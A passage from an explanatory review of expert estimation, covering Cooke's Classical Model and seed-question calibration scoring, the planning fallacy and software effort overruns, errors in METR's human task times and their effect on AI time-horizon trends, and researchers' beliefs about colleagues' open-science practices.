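AI researchers are well placed to estimate some frequencies, because many of them run experiments constantly and soon learn whether a program crashed or a test score rose. A researcher asked how many of their own training runs failed last month can recall recent cases and perhaps check a log. That estimate should be more accurate than a doctor's estimate of pneumonia, provided that the question doesn't sound like a test of competence.

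Questions about the whole field are much harder to answer, because failed experiments usually go unpublished. Suppose a technique works in 20% of attempts, and researchers publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, they would publish 18 successes and 8 failures. A careful reader would conclude that the technique works 69% of the time, and checking the literature would seem to confirm this, because the literature, like the auditors' files, is an incomplete record.

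Methods also change within months, so experience goes out of date. A researcher might have used a tool 80 times in an old version that failed 40% of the time and 20 times in a new version that fails 10% of the time. The failure rate across all 100 uses would be 34%, more than three times the current rate. Counting only the recent uses would remove this bias but leave a sample of just 20, with perhaps two failures. A doctor who has treated pneumonia for 20 years has less of this problem, because the disease changes more slowly.

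Most researchers know one laboratory well at a time. If people on two Microsoft projects could hold opposite beliefs about the same question, researchers at different companies and universities may disagree at least as much. Surveying many laboratories can average out some of these differences, but not the bias from unpublished failures, because researchers everywhere read the same published successes.

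## Expert panels scored on questions with known answers

Comparing a profession's estimates with its records shows how accurate its members are on average, but not which of them to believe. Seed questions can help show this. They are questions from the experts' own field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The best-known method that uses them is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology from the late 1980s. Governments and researchers have since used it for questions about nuclear safety, food-borne disease, volcanoes and melting ice sheets.

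### How the Classical Model scores an expert

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the procedure, in which the expert gives three values for each question. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value (the median) and a 95% chance of being below the highest. An expert asked what percentage of a conference's papers came with code might say 20, 45 and 70.

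The three values split the scale into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the bottom interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the top one. The organisers count how many fall in each interval.

Suppose there are ten seed questions, and the counts from bottom to top are 3, 3, 2 and 2. Five of the ten truths lie outside ranges that should have missed only one. To measure the mismatch, the organisers take each observed share, multiply it by the logarithm of its ratio to the expected share, and add up the results:

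0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.53

This sum, the relative information, is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. Multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives a test statistic of 2 × 10 × 0.53, or about 10.6. For a well-calibrated expert, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the fourth share is fixed once the other three are known. The expert's calibration score is the probability of a value of 10.6 or more under that distribution, which is about 0.014.

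If this expert's stated chances were right, a match this bad would come up by luck about once in 70 sets of ten questions. This 1.4% is not the chance that the expert is well calibrated. Analysts usually count a score below 0.05 as a fail, so about one in 20 perfectly calibrated experts should fail by bad luck.

The same arithmetic gives these scores for other results on ten questions:

| Truths in each interval, bottom to top | Calibration score |
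|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.014 |
| 1, 9, 0, 0 | 0.003 |

The top row is the best possible result, because the number of true values in an interval must be whole. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the gap between 0.83 and 0.39. In their example, two experts with these scores gave identical ranges and differed only in four of their medians.

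Even a brilliant expert could produce the bottom row. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues point out in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that a truth exactly equal to the expert's median counts as falling below it, so a person whose median was exactly right nine times out of ten would fail. This will almost never happen, but it shows that the score measures whether the stated chances are right, not how close the estimates are to the truth.

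An expert could get the second row's 0.55 by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the organisers find the span that covers every expert's values and the true answer, then extend it by 10% at each end. They then measure how far the expert's answer is from an even spread of probability over that span. When this span runs from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane calculate a score of 0.55 for an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70, and 1.14 for one who answers 40, 50 and 60.

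An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score. Suppose the expert with a calibration score of 0.014 has an informativeness score of 2, and a colleague has a calibration score of 0.39 and an informativeness score of 1. The products are 0.028 and 0.39, so the colleague gets 93% of their combined weight despite being half as informative. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while informativeness scores rarely differ by more than a few times, so calibration nearly always determines which expert gets more weight.

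Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight. In the usual "optimised" version, the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions, which often leaves one or two experts with almost all the weight.

### Most experts fail, but panels do better

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their fields. About three-quarters of the experts failed at the 0.05 level. In an earlier version of the analysis, 133 of 516 experts passed (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*). Most panels still had one or two members who passed. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in older studies failed.

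Combining the experts' answers helps a great deal. Hanea and Nane scored 222 combined panels as if each were a single expert, and only 6.7% failed. Some panels used equal weights and others used performance weights. Even equal weights help because the combined answer covers everyone's ranges, so the truth is less likely to fall outside it.

Even so, the combined medians were often far from the truth. For 569 questions, Cooke and colleagues divided the error by the true value:

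| Method | Within 10% of the truth | Off by at least five times the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-weighted combination | 94 | 28 |
| Equally weighted combination | 81 | 35 |
| Simple average of experts' medians | Not reported | 71 |

The simple average does badly partly because a few high answers can raise it a lot. For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of the experts' medians was 533. When the researchers instead combined the experts' full distributions and took the median, the result was close to 200 with both ways of weighting.

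Across all the questions, the simple average was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted combination. Performance weighting thus gave 39% less error than the simple average, although Cooke and colleagues call it a 65% reduction. The equally weighted combination already had 32% less error than the simple average. Performance weighting reduced the remaining error by only about another 12%, measured on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

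Most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, neither of which requires seed questions. Taking the median of the experts' best guesses might achieve some of the same gain with even less effort, but the comparison did not include that method.

### Performance weights on new questions

A fairer test uses some questions to set the experts' weights and others to score the panel. Cooke and colleagues set the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten seed questions). Performance weighting had the higher combined score (calibration times informativeness) in 42 of the 49 studies, and its score was typically 1.63 times as high.

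The advantage of performance weights came entirely from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The weights are designed to raise the combined score, so this test is somewhat favourable to the method.

Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts are better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. For the rest, the result is good evidence that some people are consistently better at stating their uncertainty, at least over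 one set of questions.

### Status is a poor guide to accuracy

Organisers usually choose experts by reputation, which is much easier than testing them but may not identify the most accurate ones. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) compared reputation with test results for 123 life scientists in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The participants ranged from novices to people with 50 years' experience. After brief introductions, they rated from 0 to 10 how well they and each of the others would do, and then answered five to ten factual questions from their field.

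Workshop participants agreed closely about who the experts were. In each workshop, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them, with coefficients from 0.68 to 0.94, even though some participants had known each other for only about a minute. People with more years of experience also got higher ratings in every workshop.

Colleagues' ratings predicted accuracy poorly. In the first round of answers, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22, where a negative value means that higher-rated people made smaller errors. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

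Reputation may help predict accuracy, but much less than the participants thought. Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing is the only way to find the accurate people, which may be a little strong. Four of the six first-round correlations were negative, as were five of the six after discussion, when the strongest was −0.47. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so each workshop could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

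In the later study of the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues also found no important relationship between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated knowledge. Participants had nominated experts to invite, but the most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not among those nominated.

Most of the people compared in these studies knew something about the subject, so the results don't show that a member of the public would do as well. For AI research, they suggest that picking only famous researchers would do little to improve an estimate.

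### Discussion and a second answer

The Great Barrier Reef study used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Participants investigate each question alone and give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth. The organisers rescale everyone's ranges to the same level of confidence, such as 80%, and show them to the group. The participants discuss the differences and then privately give a second estimate, and the organisers average the results.

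The order of the four numbers matters because thinking about both extremes first seems to reduce overconfidence. The discussion is for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence, and the experts don't have to reach agreement.

Of the 58 people who took part in both rounds of questions about the reef, 44 changed at least one best guess. Overall accuracy improved for 36 of them and fell for 8. The typical improvement was modest, but a few people made very large corrections, usually because they had misunderstood a question. The eight groups' averaged ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, close to the 80% target. After discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals.

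Burgman and colleagues also found that average accuracy improved substantially after discussion in all six workshops, but it is less clear that the discussion caused the improvement. A group's average is usually more accurate than most of its members' answers, so people who see the other answers and move toward the middle will tend to improve even without discussion. In two of the workshops, half the participants saw the others' estimates without discussing them, and excluding these participants made no important difference to the results. Neither study had a comparison group that reconsidered its answers without seeing anyone else's.

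A large online survey could therefore probably get part of the benefit by showing respondents the spread of first answers and letting them revise. This would also catch some misread questions, but it would do little to correct an error that all the respondents share, because the answers they saw would contain the same error.

### Objections to seed questions

**The seed questions may not resemble the main questions.** Someone who knows last year's test scores may be unable to predict what will happen in ten years. Hanea and Nane recommend seed questions on the same subject as the main ones and, ideally, about things that will soon become known, such as figures in an official report due next month. They also recommend using the same format, because in a couple of studies the people who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another.

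Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how much a seed can differ from the questions of interest before it stops being useful. The tests on new questions can't settle this because the new questions were also seeds. Defenders of the method can reply that without seeds there is no evidence about how well the experts judge uncertainty. The objection also matters less for retrospective estimates than for forecasts. If a survey asks how common 20 research practices are, the organisers can measure how common five of them are and use those as seeds for the other 15.

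**Weights based on only a few seeds are unstable.** With ten seeds, the chi-squared curve fits poorly, so the 0.014 in the worked example is only approximate. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds, but Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15.

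Adding seed questions helps less when their answers share a cause. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined questions of this kind, such as the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in the same year. If violence rises unexpectedly everywhere, all eight numbers will be higher than a well-calibrated expert predicted, and the expert will seem to have made eight mistakes instead of one. In simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed under the standard score, when only 5% should have. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

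Among 453 experts in 45 published studies, 75% failed under the standard calibration score. This score may make experts look worse calibrated than they are, but 53% would still fail under a generous correction that treats each study as having half as many seed questions (the questions with known answers).

AI surveys would be especially prone to this problem. The answers to seed questions about ten different benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) may all depend on whether models improved faster than people expected, in which case the ten questions would provide little more information than one.

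**Equal weights are often nearly as good.** When Hemming and colleagues applied the Classical Model to the Great Barrier Reef answers, 23 of the 58 participants passed. Performance weights gave the groups about the same typical calibration as equal weights, with somewhat narrower ranges. The researchers call the improvement modest and say it isn't guaranteed in other cases.

Calleo's simulations suggest that the optimised weights are part of the problem. On new questions, their error was between 94% and 101% of the error with equal weights. Keeping every expert and weighting each in proportion to their score reduced this to between 81% and 84%. Calleo made some of the simulated experts biased or overconfident, which makes it easier for any weighting scheme to beat equal weights. Still, using the scores to adjust every expert's influence looks safer than using them to pick one expert.

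Seeds are useful even if nobody uses them to set weights, because they show whether the panel as a whole tends to be too high, too low or too sure of itself, which equal weighting alone can't reveal. Good seeds take time to write, and in the ice-sheet study the team spent even longer agreeing on the best set than coming up with them. Organisers may doubt that seeds are worth this work if equal weights do nearly as well.

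### Seeds for a survey of AI researchers

AI researchers have begun to use structured elicitation, mostly to estimate risks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to ask cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help criminals create malware. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what was asked. The experts had 15 minutes for each task, including discussion. The method did not include scored seed questions.

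*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a larger project, also ran two rounds with the four-number format and needed 50 estimates from each expert for one ransomware scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds "simple calibration exercises" to prepare experts who have little practice with probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered judgements from 272 experts and showed each expert the others' ratings and reasons between rounds.

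No expert elicitation about AI from 2025 or 2026 appears to have weighted human experts by their scores on seed questions (questions with known answers), and the large surveys of AI authors report no such scoring. The closest example is *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which had panels of language models, not people, estimate how often AI agents had succeeded on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The study hid one result at a time and gave the panel the others. Estimates from the two leading models tested were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, but the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The same published benchmark results could serve as seed questions for human experts.

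A survey about AI research could use seeds such as these, asking for 5%, 50% and 95% values each time:

1. **Common practice.** "Of 200 randomly chosen papers from last year's NeurIPS, how many gave error bars for their main result?" The organisers would count them and keep the answer private until the survey closed.
2. **Past progress.** "What percentage of these tasks could the best public model complete two years ago?" The organisers would run the old model on tasks they had never published and show respondents a few examples.
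3. **Task time.** "How many minutes will the median of 20 experienced programmers take to do this job without AI?" The organisers would time the programmers after the survey closed.

Respondents would not be able to look up any of the three answers. This matters in an online survey because people answering remotely may find the data behind a seed question, as Hemming and colleagues warn, and an AI model with web search could find it for them in seconds. The three answers also depend on fairly separate causes, so an unexpected jump in AI progress would not make all three questions unusable.

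Three seed questions are far too few for weighting individual experts. A calibrated expert's 90% ranges would contain all three true answers only 73% of the time, and an expert whose ranges contain the truth half as often as they should would still get all three about 9% of the time. But with a thousand respondents, the organisers could measure quite precisely how far the typical answer to each question was from the truth. For weighting, they would do better to recruit a small panel and ask at least 15 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues advise against using mailed questionnaires to measure experts' uncertainty.

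No record can answer a counterfactual question, so the closest substitute for a seed question is one about the result of an unpublished randomised trial. Organisers could describe the trial's participants and tasks to the experts, ask how much AI changed the average completion time, and compare their answers with the result.

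## Recalled and predicted task times compared with measured times

An expert may know how long similar work took and still leave it out of a forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled an example from the 1970s, when he led a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, everyone on the team privately estimated how much longer a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated their team slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

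Most of the team did not know the base rate. Fox did, but his own written forecast was as short as the others'. He had the information he needed, but nobody had asked him about other teams before he answered. This is a single case, and nobody checked Fox's figures, which he gave from memory. Experimenters have since tested whether people ignore their memories of past work, and whether those memories are accurate.

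### Ignored memories or short ones

Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of expecting a project to go smoothly while knowing that most similar ones ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the standard experiments in 1994. In one, 37 psychology students predicted on average that they would finish their theses in 34 days. They took about 56 days, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

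Buehler and colleagues attributed this to people treating each new project as a special case, even though they remember past ones well enough. Students who talked aloud while predicting mostly described their plans and rarely mentioned earlier work. In another experiment, some students first recalled when they had finished past assignments, but their predictions were still too optimistic. The optimism disappeared only when students also had to describe how the present assignment could turn out like the earlier ones.

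In 2005, Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed that people do use their memories of past tasks to predict how long a new one will take, but remember those tasks as shorter than they were. Suppose a programmer has done the same job several times, and it took eight hours each time, but the programmer remembers it taking six. The programmer will then predict six hours for the next one and be wrong. Because the error is in the memory itself, a reminder of the earlier jobs would not help, but a log of how long they took would.

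Two experiments in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) support this explanation. People's estimates of past and future durations had a similar bias. Experience with the task affected both kinds of estimate in the same way, as did the delay before estimating. People did not underestimate how long a task would take when it was new to them, which fits the explanation because they had no shortened memory of the task to rely on. But the parallel could also arise if people are poor at judging how long ten minutes is, whether in the past or the future.

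Griffin and Buehler replied that the 2005 argument confused the time people spend working on a task with the date they finish it. A programmer may correctly remember that a job takes ten hours and still finish three weeks late because other work interrupted it, and a shortened memory can't explain that delay. Roy and colleagues answered that both errors could occur, which seems right. Much of the evidence that people remember tasks as shorter than they were comes from tasks lasting minutes, while the planning experiments followed assignments over days or weeks. A researcher who is asked how many hours an experiment took is mainly at risk of remembering too few. If asked when the paper will be ready, the researcher may also forget to allow for interruptions.

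### Task length and familiarity

*Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) used tasks lasting from 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the length of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of long ones, both when recalling the time and when predicting it. Psychologists call this Vierordt's law, and estimates of causes of death showed the same regressive pattern. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012), a review of research on time predictions from psychology and engineering, also found that the direction of the error depends on the size of the task.

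As with the causes of death, noise can produce some of this pattern. The pattern may weaken or reverse when researchers sort tasks by estimated length instead of actual length. In 2012, Magne Jørgensen, Torleif Halkjelsvik and Barbara Kitchenham found this problem in research on project costs. Studies that sorted projects by actual cost found bigger percentage overruns on bigger projects, while studies that sorted them by estimated cost found no increase or even a decrease. Correcting a forecast requires studies that sort by estimated cost, because only the estimate is available when a project starts.

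The 2007 experiments also suggest that familiarity can make predictions worse. A researcher who has often run a certain kind of experiment, but never timed it, may be more optimistic than a newcomer about how long the next one will take.

### Software projects and their overruns

Software companies usually estimate the effort a project will need and then log the hours, so the two can be compared. In 2003 Kjetil Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed surveys of such projects and found that 60% to 80% had gone over their planned effort or schedule. Average overruns were 30% to 40%, well below the 89% in a widely quoted report by the Standish Group, a consultancy. In 2014 Jørgensen put the average overrun at about 30% and saw no sign that it had improved over the decades.

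Projects can overrun by 30% on average even if the estimators weren't optimistic. Suppose five firms bid for a job that will take 1,000 hours. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, and the customer picks the lowest. The lowest of five such estimates averages about 770 hours, so the winner will typically overrun by about 30%. Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad have written about this effect, the winner's curse, in software projects. Projects inside a company usually have no bidding, but managers can cause the same problem by approving the ones that look cheapest.

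The logged times may also depend partly on the estimates. Programmers with a generous estimate may spend the spare hours polishing their work, which would make the estimate look accurate.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how much effort a piece of work needed and others how much of it they could complete in a given number of hours. The second question produced much lower effort estimates for the same work. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. A survey that asks researchers how many experiments they could run in a week may therefore get more optimistic answers than one that asks how long an experiment takes.

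*A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) found no substantial evidence that formal models were more accurate than experts. Of 15 studies that compared the two, five found experts more accurate, five found models more accurate and five found no difference.

Feedback also helps less than one might expect. Tanja Gruschke and Jørgensen followed five students and ten professionals who repeatedly estimated how long a programming task would take, said how sure they were, did the work and then learned how far off they had been. Most were overconfident at the start and stayed that way. To improve, they seemed to need an explicit method for judging uncertainty rather than intuition, but the method alone was not enough. The sample was small, but the clinicians in the blood pressure study also had results available and learned little from them.

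### Using records of past work

If people make optimistic predictions because they remember tasks as shorter than they were, correcting their memories should make their predictions more accurate. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) tested this in three experiments. In the first two, students counted papers or wrote essays, and learned how long they had taken on a similar task before they predicted the next one. In the third, people recruited at places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades learned how long the task took other people on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments.

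These experiments don't show whether people predict badly because they misremember how long past tasks took or because they ignore the past. Telling people how long they took last time corrects a bad memory, but it also makes them think about the past just before they predict, which should help if they had been ignoring it. The remedy is the same in either case, and it only requires a record of how long earlier tasks took.

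A more formal remedy is reference class forecasting, which Bent Flyvbjerg developed for large transport projects from Kahneman and Tversky's ideas. The forecaster collects similar past projects, sees how they turned out and assumes that the new one will turn out like the rest. For example, suppose a team has finished ten similar jobs, and dividing the actual time by the estimate gives these ratios:

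0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 3.0

The team now estimates that a new job will take ten days. The median of the ten ratios is 1.25, so the corrected forecast is 12.5 days. Eight of the ratios lie between 0.9 and 2.2, which gives a range of 9 to 22 days. Jørgensen and Sjøberg proposed this way of building ranges from past accuracy and demonstrated it on 145 software tasks.

In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested reference class forecasting on data from real projects. It predicted cost and duration better than the standard project-management methods they compared it with. But the method requires someone to decide which projects are similar, which is hard to do well. In a small experiment by Jørgensen and Sjøberg, software estimators differed greatly in how they used similar past projects. Some relied on resemblance to an earlier project even in settings too uncertain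 for that to work.

The reference class must also include projects that failed. If Kahneman had looked only at finished curricula, he would have forecast seven to ten years and missed the 40% chance of never finishing. For a new AI experiment, there may be no similar past experiments, and abandoned ones are the least likely to have been recorded.

### Human times in tests of AI systems

METR uses task times to measure what AI models can do. It has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and ranks the tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

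Most of the tasks come from a collection called HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). According to METR's 2025 paper on HCAST, skilled people spent more than 1,500 hours on 563 timed attempts. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes after asking an expert.

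As models improved, METR added longer tasks, and more of the human times became estimates:

| Version of the task suite | Estimated times, all tasks | Estimated times, tasks of 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2025 | 21 of 169 (12%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 29% of 228 | 26 of 31 (84%) |

The figures for long tasks come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the 29% comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Even the remaining five long tasks may not have true measured times. The suite contains five tasks from the RE-Bench set. People worked on these for a fixed eight hours, trying to get the best score they could, and METR counts them as eight-hour tasks. If these are the remaining five, nobody has timed a person finishing any of the long tasks at their own pace.

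A research note by METR (2026) compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's "true" length, which the note inferred from the timed attempts. For an estimate of eight hours, that range is 2 to 32 hours. Single timed attempts were not much more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about three. The main advantage of measurement is that METR can average several attempts. Based on the note's figure for noise, 80% of averages of four successful attempts should fall within a factor of about 1.6.

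The estimates METR relies on may be less accurate than this, because METR could check estimates only for tasks that someone had completed. It mostly uses estimates for tasks that no one has completed, which are likely to be harder to judge.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same problems in one of METR's own programs. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so an estimate of 5 minutes could be right for a maintainer but wrong by a factor of 16 for a contractor. METR's tasks need less background knowledge than ordinary work, which reduces the problem, but asking how long "an expert" would take without specifying which kind could still produce larger errors than those in the research note.

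### What the errors do to the trend

Suppose every human time in the suite is twice as long as it should be. Every model's time horizon will then be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons will still double at the same rate. An error that depends on the length of the task also changes the doubling time. The formula from the research on causes of death shows by how much:

estimated time = a × (true time)^b

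A true horizon of h is estimated as a × h^b. If the true horizon doubles every D months, the estimated one grows by a factor of 2^b over the same period, so it doubles every D/b months. With a constant twofold error, a is 2 and b is 1, so the doubling time doesn't change. Progress looks faster than it is if people overestimate long tasks more than short ones (b above 1), and slower if they underestimate long tasks more (b below 1).

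In this invented example, the true horizon doubles every four months:

| Month | True horizon | All times twice too long | Right at 15 minutes, twice too long at 4 hours | Right at 15 minutes, half as long as they should be at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 min | 30 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| 4 | 30 min | 1 h | 36 min | 25 min |
| 8 | 1 h | 2 h | 1 h 25 min | 42 min |
| 12 | 2 h | 4 h | 3 h 22 min | 1 h 11 min |
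| 16 | 4 h | 8 h | 8 h | 2 h |
| **Doubling time** | 4 months | 4 months | 3.2 months | 5.3 months |

The constant twofold error and the error that reaches twofold only at 4 hours both give a horizon of eight hours in month 16, so nobody could distinguish them using only the latest model's horizon. But they affect extrapolation very differently. Kwa and colleagues started from a model with a horizon of 39 minutes and calculated that horizons would reach a month of work 4.8 years later if past trends continued. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

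An error of this kind has already appeared in practice. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems that annotators sorted by how long they expected each to take. METR had contractors attempt a few of them:

| Annotators' category | Time used in the analysis | Contractors' average time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 32.9 min |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 min | 131.6 min |

The four problems in the first category took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one fell within that category's time range. The annotators were imagining an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the program. The contractors hadn't done this, and the difference matters most for quick repairs. With the annotators' times, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Taken literally, the two rows give a b of about 2.5, more than enough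 to explain the gap, but that value is very rough because it comes from only six problems.

METR's main trend seems much less vulnerable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis that ErnestScribbler (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong, varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the human times shared an error as large as the typical difference between people, the horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the times for those tasks are too short for a typical expert, and AI has progressed faster than the trend suggests.

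There are also reasons to think that the times for the longest tasks are too long, and other reasons to think they are too short. METR's research note argues that most of them are probably too long, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for noise would cut the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, by perhaps 25% to 40%, though METR stresses how uncertain this is. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5, so it would also make recent progress look slower. But Kwa and colleagues point out that METR counts only successful attempts, which tend to be quicker, and that people often fail more than half the time on long tasks. When the LessWrong reanalysis took failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The two corrections are similar in size, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

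Even exact human task times would not perfectly measure how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Measuring human times is becoming less practical as models improve. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. The longest tasks in that suite already took people about 30 hours. Four successful attempts at one 30-hour task would take 120 hours of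 skilled work, plus any time spent on failed attempts. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from AI performance, without new human studies. This would be cheaper, but a time horizon is supposed to compare AI with people, and the comparison would no longer be independent if the human times were derived from AI results.

METR could fairly easily detect a twofold bias in its time estimates by timing only some of the long tasks. If people completed a random 20 of the 26 long tasks with estimated times, once each, the average ratio of estimated to measured time would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.3, based on the noise figures in METR's note. However, many attempts would fail, and dropping those tasks would bring back the bias toward quick successes.

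## What researchers believe their colleagues do and think

Checking what researchers believe about their colleagues requires questioning the colleagues or counting what they do. A few research teams have asked the same people about themselves and about their field. If the respondents represent the field, comparing the two sets of answers shows how accurate their beliefs about colleagues are.

### Sharing data and registering plans

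In *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023) asked economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists about posting data or code online, which lets others check a result. They also asked about preregistration, which means recording hypotheses or planned analyses before a study begins. They contacted people who had published in leading journals and PhD students at highly ranked North American departments, paid them to take part, and got replies from 3,257 of them (53%).

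Of the respondents, 52% had posted data or code at least once and 25% had preregistered a study. In all four disciplines, respondents on average underestimated how many of their colleagues posted data or code. They also underestimated preregistration in psychology and political science, where it is most common, and underestimated how many colleagues supported both practices.

Respondents don't seem to have exaggerated their own records much. Ferguson and colleagues checked the answers of a sample of respondents against public websites and confirmed 91% of the economists' answers and 75% to 80% of the psychologists'. The psychologists' errors went in both directions. An automated search of the main archives missed 70% of the data and code that scholars had posted, so anyone who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that respondents were exaggerating.

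The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Respondents said whether they had *ever* posted data or code, but estimated what percentage of their colleagues "publicly post data or code online". Suppose every researcher has written five papers and each paper has a one in five chance of coming with data. About 67% of researchers will have posted data at least once, but only 20% of papers will come with data. A respondent who answers 20% may be thinking of how often people post, in which case the answer is right. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, and also that their respondents were a fairly elite group, while the estimates were about whole disciplines.

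Rapid change could have added to the error. Among scholars who had their PhD by 2009, the share who had ever used an open practice rose from 49% in 2010 to 87% in 2020, according to the dates they remembered. An estimate based on what was common in 2015 would have been too low by 2020. The correct answer also depends on whom a respondent counts as a colleague, because 77% of these scholars had posted data or code, compared with 52% of the whole sample, which included many students.

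### Practices that researchers may not admit

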